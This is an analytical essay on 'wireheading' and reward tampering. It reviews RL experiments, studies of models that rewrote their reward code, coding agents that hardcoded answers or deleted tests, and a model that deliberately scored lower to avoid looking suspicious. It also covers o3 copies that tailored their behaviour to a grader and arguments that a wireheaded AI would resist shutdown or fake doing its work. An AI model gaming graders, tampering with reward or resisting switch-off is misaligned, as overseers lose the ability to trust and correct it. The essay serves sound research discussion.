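His agents moved around small grid worlds. In the main one, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and it earns nearly 1 point if it gets there quickly. It also earns reward by relieving three growing needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. If the needs are h₁, h₂ and h₃, their combined strength is

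D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Each need starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The middle terms cancel and D can't be negative, so an agent can never earn more than 0.75 this way, no matter how often its needs grow back and it relieves them.

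Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. A perfect planner would use it once or twice in an episode and still go to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts and found that such a route was worth at least 1.46 points after discounting in every one. Ignoring the goal could never earn more than 0.75 points.

The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, the agent has to find a key and then fetch a ball from a locked room. The agents solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it.

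### Why the agents never learned the task

Metoyer's agents did nearly everything at random and did not keep pressing the reset button. An agent that chose at random among its seven actions would press reset on about 14 per cent of steps, and the trained agents pressed it on between 6 and 27 per cent. They picked up the key in most DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

Metoyer thinks aimless behaviour already earned too much reward. An agent that presses reset now and then, even by accident, keeps its needs low and collects most of the 0.75 points. The learning algorithm then receives many small rewards for relief and very few for reaching the goal, and the small ones may keep it from learning from the others. He did not test this explanation, but the training records fit it. A typical agent first reached the goal by chance after about 27,000 of its 2 million steps.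 Of the 77 agents that reached the goal at least once and later failed, only 7 had ever learned to reach it reliably.

This is a failure of learning, unlike the planned seizure of reward in the classic argument. An agent that understood its situation would have reset its needs and gone to fetch the key. These agents are more like the hungry rats that pressed for current while food was within reach, because in both cases easy relief kept them from something worth more. But Metoyer's agents were less purposeful than Olds's rats, which ran faster and faster to the pedal. The agents wandered about and used the button about as often as expected by chance.

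Something similar happened in *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building things. Baker and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for each new item it obtained. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found that if it clicked on a recipe and closed the window at the right moment, the item appeared among its possessions without being made. The agent got the reward but couldn't use the item. Without a real crafting table, it could not make a pickaxe, so it missed all the larger rewards that came later. When the researchers started instead from a model trained on the opening minutes of human games, which could already make the basic tools, the agent avoided this problem.

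Metoyer found that penalizing the agent for each press was enough to make it do the task again. The table gives the results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs.

| Price of a press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Steps on which the agent pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

He calculated that in a simpler grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing passes about 0.011. The lowest penalty in the table is just under that figure, and the agents given it kept pressing. In the same setting, agents with no needs solved 11 of 20 runs, and agents with needs but no reset action solved all 20. Agents that could use the reset action to give themselves the extra reward did worse than agents with no extra reward.

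Metoyer wrote down his predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. He expected a penalty of 0.1 to make little difference, with about 3 agents in 20 solving the task, but all 20 did. He also wrongly expected many of the failed agents to have learned the task and then unlearned it. He thought agents in the second grid world would keep farming reward by dropping the key and picking it up again, as many had in DoorKey, but almost all of them had stopped by the end of training.

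He deserves credit for reporting these failures, which changed his account of what went wrong. The results still call for caution, partly because he kept the dated records of his predictions himself, so nobody else can confirm when he made them. He also worked out that solving earns more reward only after the experiments were over. Nearly all the agents learned with the same settings, and making them less random might have changed the result.

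### Altering the scorer

Metoyer gave his agents a reset button, and Africa and Ting let their models fill in their own marks. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) reported something different: language models that went looking for their reward function and rewrote it. Denison and colleagues trained the models on a series of environments with increasing scope for gaming, then put them in a new one where they could edit the code that computed their reward. The training had not taught them to do this, but a few did, in under 1 per cent of trials. Retraining the models to stop gaming did not fully eliminate the behaviour, and including harmlessness training in the original training did not prevent it.

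Those models are now old, and the experiment matters mainly because it showed that such a thing could happen. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed it along with 18 other studies. For each study, three of them judged whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the subject fully, and whether the results would hold in real use. They gave Denison's study "proceed with caution" on all three questions and called its evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. Their main doubt is that models might never tamper with anything without such an artificial course of training.

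Anthropic's study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) bears on that doubt because it concerns a company's actual training. It came out too late for Uuk and colleagues, who stopped searching for studies in August 2025. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it, with related work, as evidence that rewarding a model for hacks can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, such as sabotaging code or oversight and deceiving people about the use of tools. This doesn't show that the model was trying to increase its reward signal, since sabotage would often do nothing to increase it.

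Coding agents offer a more everyday comparison, because they can cheat on a test or interfere with it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports the two separately. On 145 unambiguous problems, three commercial agents rarely wrote the expected answers straight into their programs, and the worst did so on about 2 per cent. One agent modified the test file on one problem and deleted it on about five. On nine ambiguous problems, the agents wrote in the answers between 22 and 44 per cent of the time, and none modified or deleted the test files.

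The 44 per cent rate is unreliable because it represents only four of nine problems. Still, the agents cheated far more when the problem was ambiguous, and they did it by writing answers the tests would accept. The deletions are harder to interpret, because an agent may delete a test file to avoid failing or to clear up files that seem unneeded.

After OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a security evaluation in July 2026, METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An agent could use that understanding equally well to change the scorer or simply to pass the evaluation.

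### Working for the grader

Some models do write about graders while they work. Anthropic has described early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculating about what a grader would probably check and tailoring their answers to it. It has also described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its willingness to give up part of its score to avoid getting caught would be odd in a system that pursued only a high score.

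The reasons a model writes down may not be what causes its behavior, so Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to change what models believed about the grader. They could have put the same claims in the prompt, but some were absurd, such as the claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. A model that read this in a prompt might not believe it, and might also guess that it was being tested. One model chose the user's preference over the grader's on the grounds that graders would reward this.

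They applied the method to copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest and then finds that it can finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

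| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was clearly following the grader. But the belief that graders reward finishing did not make it more dishonest, since it broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents. The large change came from the belief that graders reward honesty, which made the model keep its word. That honesty would last only as long as the belief, which is a problem even though a developer could find it encouraging that the model would behave well whenever it thought a grader wanted it to.

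The same pattern appeared in harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the copies of o3 became more responsive on average to the grader's preferences during training. When Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between other authorities, with no grader involved, the responses changed comparatively little. The trend varied between tests and comes from a single training run of an older model.

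Rewarding a model for cheating had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version trained to cheat. This may help explain why hacking spreads to other bad behaviour, as in the Anthropic study. A model that earns reward for passing tests it should have failed may learn that pleasing the grader is separate from doing the job. Developers can reduce this spread by telling the model during training that they want it to hack, so that hacking is no longer disobedient, but some of the bad behaviour may remain.

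In further tests, two of the o3 copies wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts and acted to suit the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. A developer who relied on reading the model's reasoning would probably miss some of these cases. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

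These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model try to satisfy its grader, but much weaker evidence that the model wants reward for its own sake, since the method can't show why the model tries to satisfy the grader. The late copy of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, above the 70 per cent that Turner named. But in that test the model satisfied the grader by finishing the task, so it never had to choose between finishing the task and getting a higher reward, and it had no way to alter the reward signal.

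## What the image of the wirehead made clearer and what it obscured

The word "wirehead" still brings to mind Owen Jennison grinning in his armchair, or a rat at its lever, although nothing in these experiments looked much like Jennison. In that image, a wire runs into the machinery, and the victim acts on itself, feels pleasure, and becomes addicted and passive. Each of these elements has affected what people expect of machines.

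### The wire and the lever

The wire may be the most useful part of the image, because it shows that reward has to reach a learner by some physical route. Nick Bostrom (2014), in the chapter *Is the Default Outcome Doom?* of *Superintelligence*, used "wireheading" for an AI that seizes control of its reward mechanism. He pointed out that people and animals have to act in the world to bring about the state of mind they want. A digital mind with full control of its internal state could set the state it wants directly, and would no longer need the actions that used to produce it.

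The same image led people to look for a reward centre inside the machine. In a 2015 Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander argued that people can't tamper with their reward centres because these lie deep inside their heads, whereas a superintelligent machine would know exactly where its own was and could reprogram it. This assumes that a program has a reward centre as a brain does. But a chatbot's reward may depend on the opinion of a rater in another country, and after training there may be no reward for it to tamper with. An engineer who pictures a wire will probably think of protecting the stored score before protecting the rater.

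The lever suggests that the agent stimulates its own reward mechanism, but some definitions are broader. AISafety.info's definition requires only that something stimulate the mechanism directly, so an engineer who typed a large number into the cleaning robot's memory would have wireheaded it. Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, includes accidents. His example is a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb for ever. He distinguishes this from a machine that cleverly rewrites its own code.

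The light is real, so the robot at the lightbulb hasn't faked anything. It fails because it lacks anything like boredom. Tomasik notes that a learner without boredom, or without rewards that shrink as it gets more of them, may exploit one source until it dies of exhaustion. Designers could fix this by making each further minute of light worth less, but that wouldn't stop a machine that could rewrite the rule.

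### Pleasure and addiction

Yampolskiy warned against equating a machine's seizure of its reward with human pleasure-seeking. He wrote that the comparison was tempting, but that he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. Designers could punish a machine by taking points away, but they would have no reason to think it found this painful. He added that the machine might still react dangerously to the loss, so how it behaves and whether it feels anything are separate questions. But when he returned to the subject in *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), he titled the chapter "Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines", which makes the comparison without the warning.

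The wirehead's pleasure also brings in an old argument about how people should live. Qualia Computing's *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time, and defends them. It says the idea is usually a "conversation stopper", which people bring up to make hedonism look absurd. This argument doesn't bear on the cleaning robot, because a score of 1,000 in its memory doesn't show whether anyone is happy.

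Addiction had more influence on people's predictions. Alexander described patients with electrodes who pressed the button thousands of times an hour, forgot love, money and friendship, and ferociously defended the button if anyone tried to take it away. He concluded that any mind that learns from reward has the same design flaw. His description of the patients fits Olds's rats better than Portenoy's patient, who at times begged her family to limit her access to the device.

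Addiction displaces a person's other goals, but an agent built to maximise reward loses no other goal when it overwrites its score, because it never had one. A trained robot whose goal is to clear litter does have something to lose, which gives it a reason not to tamper if it can foresee the effect. The comparison with addiction therefore seems to fit well only a learner that comes across an easy reward by accident and changes as a result. Alexander hints at this in his essay when he asks how a person can understand wireheading perfectly well and feel no urge to find an electrode, which would be strange if every reward-learner had the flaw.

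Human comparisons also make it easy to assume that a machine wants reward. *Self-dialogue*, an imagined argument between an optimist and a pessimist, describes a machine that gives you cookies whenever something random happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. You don't start to care about clouds, and if you could hack the machine and take the cookies with no other downside, you would. The pessimist expects an advanced AI to grab its reward button in the same way. The optimist replies that language models trained on human feedback don't seem to be like that, and mentions an experiment in which a model acted as if it wanted to be harmless more than to get a high score.

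This example depends on the person already liking cookies when they meet the machine. A neural network at the start of training has no liking for the number that will be used to adjust it, and Turner and his critics disagree about whether it acquires one.

### One word for people and machines

Because the word first referred to people, writers can apply it to whole societies as well as to machines. Tomasik reports a friend's suggestion that society is moving towards wireheading, with junk food, films and video games. Alexey Turchin and a co-author consider whether wireheading could contribute to the decline of civilisation. They discuss alcohol, gambling, "likes" on social networks and dangerous sports, describe theft as an attempt to hijack a reward, and mention in passing that AIs have the problem too.

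When "wireheading" can mean electricity, cocaine or a large number in a computer's memory, it is easy to cite evidence about one as if it were evidence about another. Turchin and his co-author, for example, cite Olds and Milner's 1954 paper for the claim that rats pressed a lever for cocaine until they starved, but Olds and Milner gave their rats electric current.

Remedies also differ between machines and people. A government worried about opioids might restrict the supply or treat the patients. If a coding agent edits its tests, its developers can start by using a copy of the tests that it can't edit, without having to treat a craving in the agent.

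### What the name was good for

The image of the wirehead made it easy to see that a signal can stop matching what it is meant to measure. Someone who has heard about a rat that ignores its food for an electric current can understand the main idea without equations.

The comparison with animals also suggested new arguments about when an AI might fail. Alexander noted that animals never evolved defences against heroin in hundreds of millions of years, because until recently none was clever enough to make the pure drug. A brain that works well in a rat becomes dangerous in a species that can make such drugs. By analogy, he thought a reward-learning AI might work well at the level of a dog, and again at the level of a person, then fail suddenly once it was clever enough to reach its own reward, with no warning from tests of the weaker versions.

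This argument has merit, but it underestimates how easily a weak system can tamper with its reward if the designers leave that reward within reach. Alexander wrote that AIs as clever as a dog would not learn to do it. Yet Eurisko's rule h59 put its own name on other rules' discoveries, and Africa and Ting needed only small language models to get inflated grades. Alexander himself recalled a program that evolved code that set its own fitness score absurdly high, though he could no longer find the source.

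Hibbard thought the analogy with the rats was exact for reinforcement-learning agents. He added that it can't be exact for agents without a reward signal, since nothing in them corresponds to the electric current applied to the rats' brains. This use of the comparison seems sound because he stated its limits.

The name also came early. Yudkowsky defined it for AI in 2001, ten years before Ring and Orseau published the delusion box and eighteen before Everitt and colleagues formally analyzed reward tampering. Alexander used wireheading as the first of three examples to show that people could do useful research on AI safety long before anyone built a dangerous machine. Lenat had run into the problem in Eurisko without needing the word. A memorable name presumably helped keep people discussing it, though it is hard to know how much.

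### The harmless addict

The wirehead's passivity matters most for safety, because an AI that behaved like one of Niven's wireheads would be useless but harmless. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018), in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., 'The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence'*, repeated it on a computer security site that April, having found it on Jason Kottke's blog.

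Kottke's *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the joke as an answer to Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Kottke imagines the AI foreseeing how difficult this would be and choosing to "self-medicate" until it no longer cares about paperclips, then doing the AI equivalent of drinking piña coladas on a beach. He later added a passage from a 1971 novel by Stanisław Lem, in which a smart machine first works out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it.

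*The Lebowski Theorem*, a LessWrong post, tries to give the most charitable version of the argument that an AI would wirehead rather than cause a catastrophe. Suppose an AI's task is to maximise smiles. It could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it could also feed its cameras pictures of smiles, raise the smile counter, or bribe someone to change its code. The post argues that for any catastrophe, a trick like these would earn the same score sooner and with less risk of failure, so the AI would choose the trick and nobody would die. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, another forum post, predicts that this will be the most common way for advanced AI to fail. The machine would "brick" itself, ignoring commands and everything else.

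Tomasik thinks simple learners that found the equivalent of a drug would mostly get stuck and accomplish little, as the agent in Aslanides's browser demonstration did.

For more capable machines, the joke depends on laziness. A reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* objected that "bother" and "harder" were strange words for an AI, and that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs. Lebowski avoids work because he dislikes it, but an agent that maximises reward has no dislike of work unless its reward function penalises effort. The careful version of the argument relies on speed and the chance of success rather than laziness, but it explains only why the AI would seize its reward first, not why it would do nothing afterwards.

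Bostrom had answered this four years before Handelman's post. He noted that even a junkie acts to secure his supply. A wireheaded AI would want to maximise its future reward, and keeping the signal at its maximum might take very little of its time or intelligence. It could spend the rest on making the signal larger or longer-lasting, or on preventing interruptions. Another backup system would always be of some use, and if the AI ran out of ideas for protecting itself, it could build more computers to look for better ones. Bostrom concluded that a goal that looks self-limiting could lead a sufficiently powerful agent to expand without limit.

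### What decides between idleness and defence

The time horizon makes a large difference. Suppose the cleaning robot has overwritten its score and now gets 1 point at every step, the most its learning algorithm accepts. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone notices and switches the reward off for good. The robot can sit idle, or it can spend one step, without reward, on a defence that makes it safe for ever if it gets through that step. With a discount factor of g, the totals are

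idle: 1 / (1 − 0.99g)

defence: 0.99g / (1 − g)

| Discount factor | Total if it sits idle | Total if it defends itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 8.91 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 98.0 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 989.0 |

All four robots have the same goal and have already achieved it, but only the two more patient ones resist anyone who tries to switch them off. The other two behave like addicts in a chair. If a robot could defend itself without giving up any reward, which Bostrom thought possible, even the most impatient one in the table would gain a little by doing so.

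One of Bostrom's own proposals relied on making an AI impatient. Its designers could give it the final goal of receiving secret strings of numbers, which it could not produce by wireheading and which the designers would destroy if it tried to seize them. The first string would provide 99 per cent of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second 99 per cent of what remained, and so on, so the next string would always be worth 99 times as much as all the later ones together. If rebelling carried at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next string and cooperating carried less than 1 per cent, the AI would cooperate. Bostrom also noted that the AI might not trust people to hand over the strings, and that people might not be able to tell whether it had served them well.

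The content of the goal matters too. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, mentions that easily fulfilled goals, like short time horizons, should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove once it has done useful work. It argues that an AI doesn't need dangerous intermediate steps to reach an easy goal. A wirehead's reward is also easy to reach, but the wirehead has to keep receiving it, whereas a shutdown-seeking AI needs to be shut down only once and has nothing to guard afterwards.

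An agent's strength affects how it would defend itself. Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited expansion applies to an AI that nobody can stop. One reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* pointed out that a weaker AI that simply hacked its reward would be turned off within days. But an AI that could foresee this would have a reason to keep appearing to do its job. The cleaning robot could overwrite its score and still put the litter in the bin, so that nobody thought to check its memory. It would appear to work properly for as long as pretending was its safest option.

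Wireheading might not keep AI systems harmless, because companies don't want idle machines. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* observes that to get past the stage at which their systems made themselves useless, developers would need special safeguards that made the reward function harder to reach. They would then keep changing the design until they had a system that did something.

The dispute so far assumes an AI that wants reward. An AI that really wants paperclips would reject a false count of paperclips, as Omohundro's chess machine rejected a false count of wins. *The Lebowski Theorem* gives the harmless-addict side a good answer. If designers can make an AI understand what winning at chess means, so that it refuses every way of cheating, they should also be able to make it understand what it means not to endanger anyone. The post's final point for the critics is that designers will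 have many chances to get the safeguards wrong, and one failure could be catastrophic. The comforting conclusion holds only if every powerful AI is a wirehead and stays idle.

### Junkies in the headlines

In 2021 the historian Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wrote a long popular history of the idea. The Conversation first published it as *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*. The Next Web then ran it as *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), and The Independent ran it under both their names as *Can artificial intelligence become addicted?*, with a line about whether a machine might turn into a "super-junkie". The Conversation also released a podcast version, *Wireheading*, which described wireheading as the AI version of drug addiction. Someone looking for press reports could easily count these four versions of one essay as separate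 reports.

The article is more careful than its headlines. Moynihan and Sandberg say that no rats died in the original experiments, explain that the current may have caused wanting without liking, and warn that people tend to imagine machines behaving like humans. They also repeat Bostrom's point that a wireheaded machine might not be in a stupor.

Moynihan and Sandberg are less careful about what counts as wireheading. They apply the word to the boat that went round in circles collecting points, and to a kitchen robot that is rewarded for using cleaning fluid and so pours it down the sink. Neither machine has tampered with its reward signal, and the fault is in what the designers chose to reward. They also treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as other names for the same glitch. They add that such an agent comes to pursue reward for its own sake, which is the claim Turner disputes.

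Boing Boing's *Wireheading*, a short item from January 2020, accurately passes on Armstrong's examples of barometers and domes, and jokes that an AI deserves bonus points if the measurements it tampers with travel down an actual wire. But it gets the fiction wrong, saying that Niven's junkies have "tasps", wires in their brains that feed them ecstasy until they starve. In Niven's books, the wire runs to a droud, and a tasp is a device that stimulates someone else's brain from a distance.

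Confusing the droud with the tasp makes it harder to tell which AI failure a writer is worried about. The droud is closer to a machine that takes over its own reward, while the tasp is closer to a machine that acts on people's brains to make them happy.

### Other names

Recent researchers have used several terms in their titles. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* kept the old term in 2025. That year Shihab and colleagues used "reward hacking", as did Anthropic in its study of misaligned behaviour that spread from cheating in training. In 2026 Osei used "specification gaming", as did Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues used "reward-seeking" that year, and Redwood Research wrote about "fitness-seekers".

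These seven titles are too few to show a trend, and they don't show that anyone rejected "wireheading". The researchers were mostly studying different things. Nishimura-Gasparian's models cheated without altering the scoring program, which few definitions would count as wireheading, and Redwood's term covers goals other than reward. Africa and Ting had a reason to keep the old word because they wanted to distinguish control of the measurement from the ordinary problem of a badly chosen reward.

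The other names also have connotations. "Specification gaming" draws attention to the rule the designers wrote, which helps if the rule is at fault but is less helpful if the machine has replaced it. "Reward hacking" sounds like a break-in, though most of what it covers involves no tampering. "Reward-seeking" has nothing to do with wires or drugs, but it sounds like a claim about motive. Someone who reads only the title of the paper by Højmark and colleagues may think the model wants reward for its own sake, which the paper's definition does not require.
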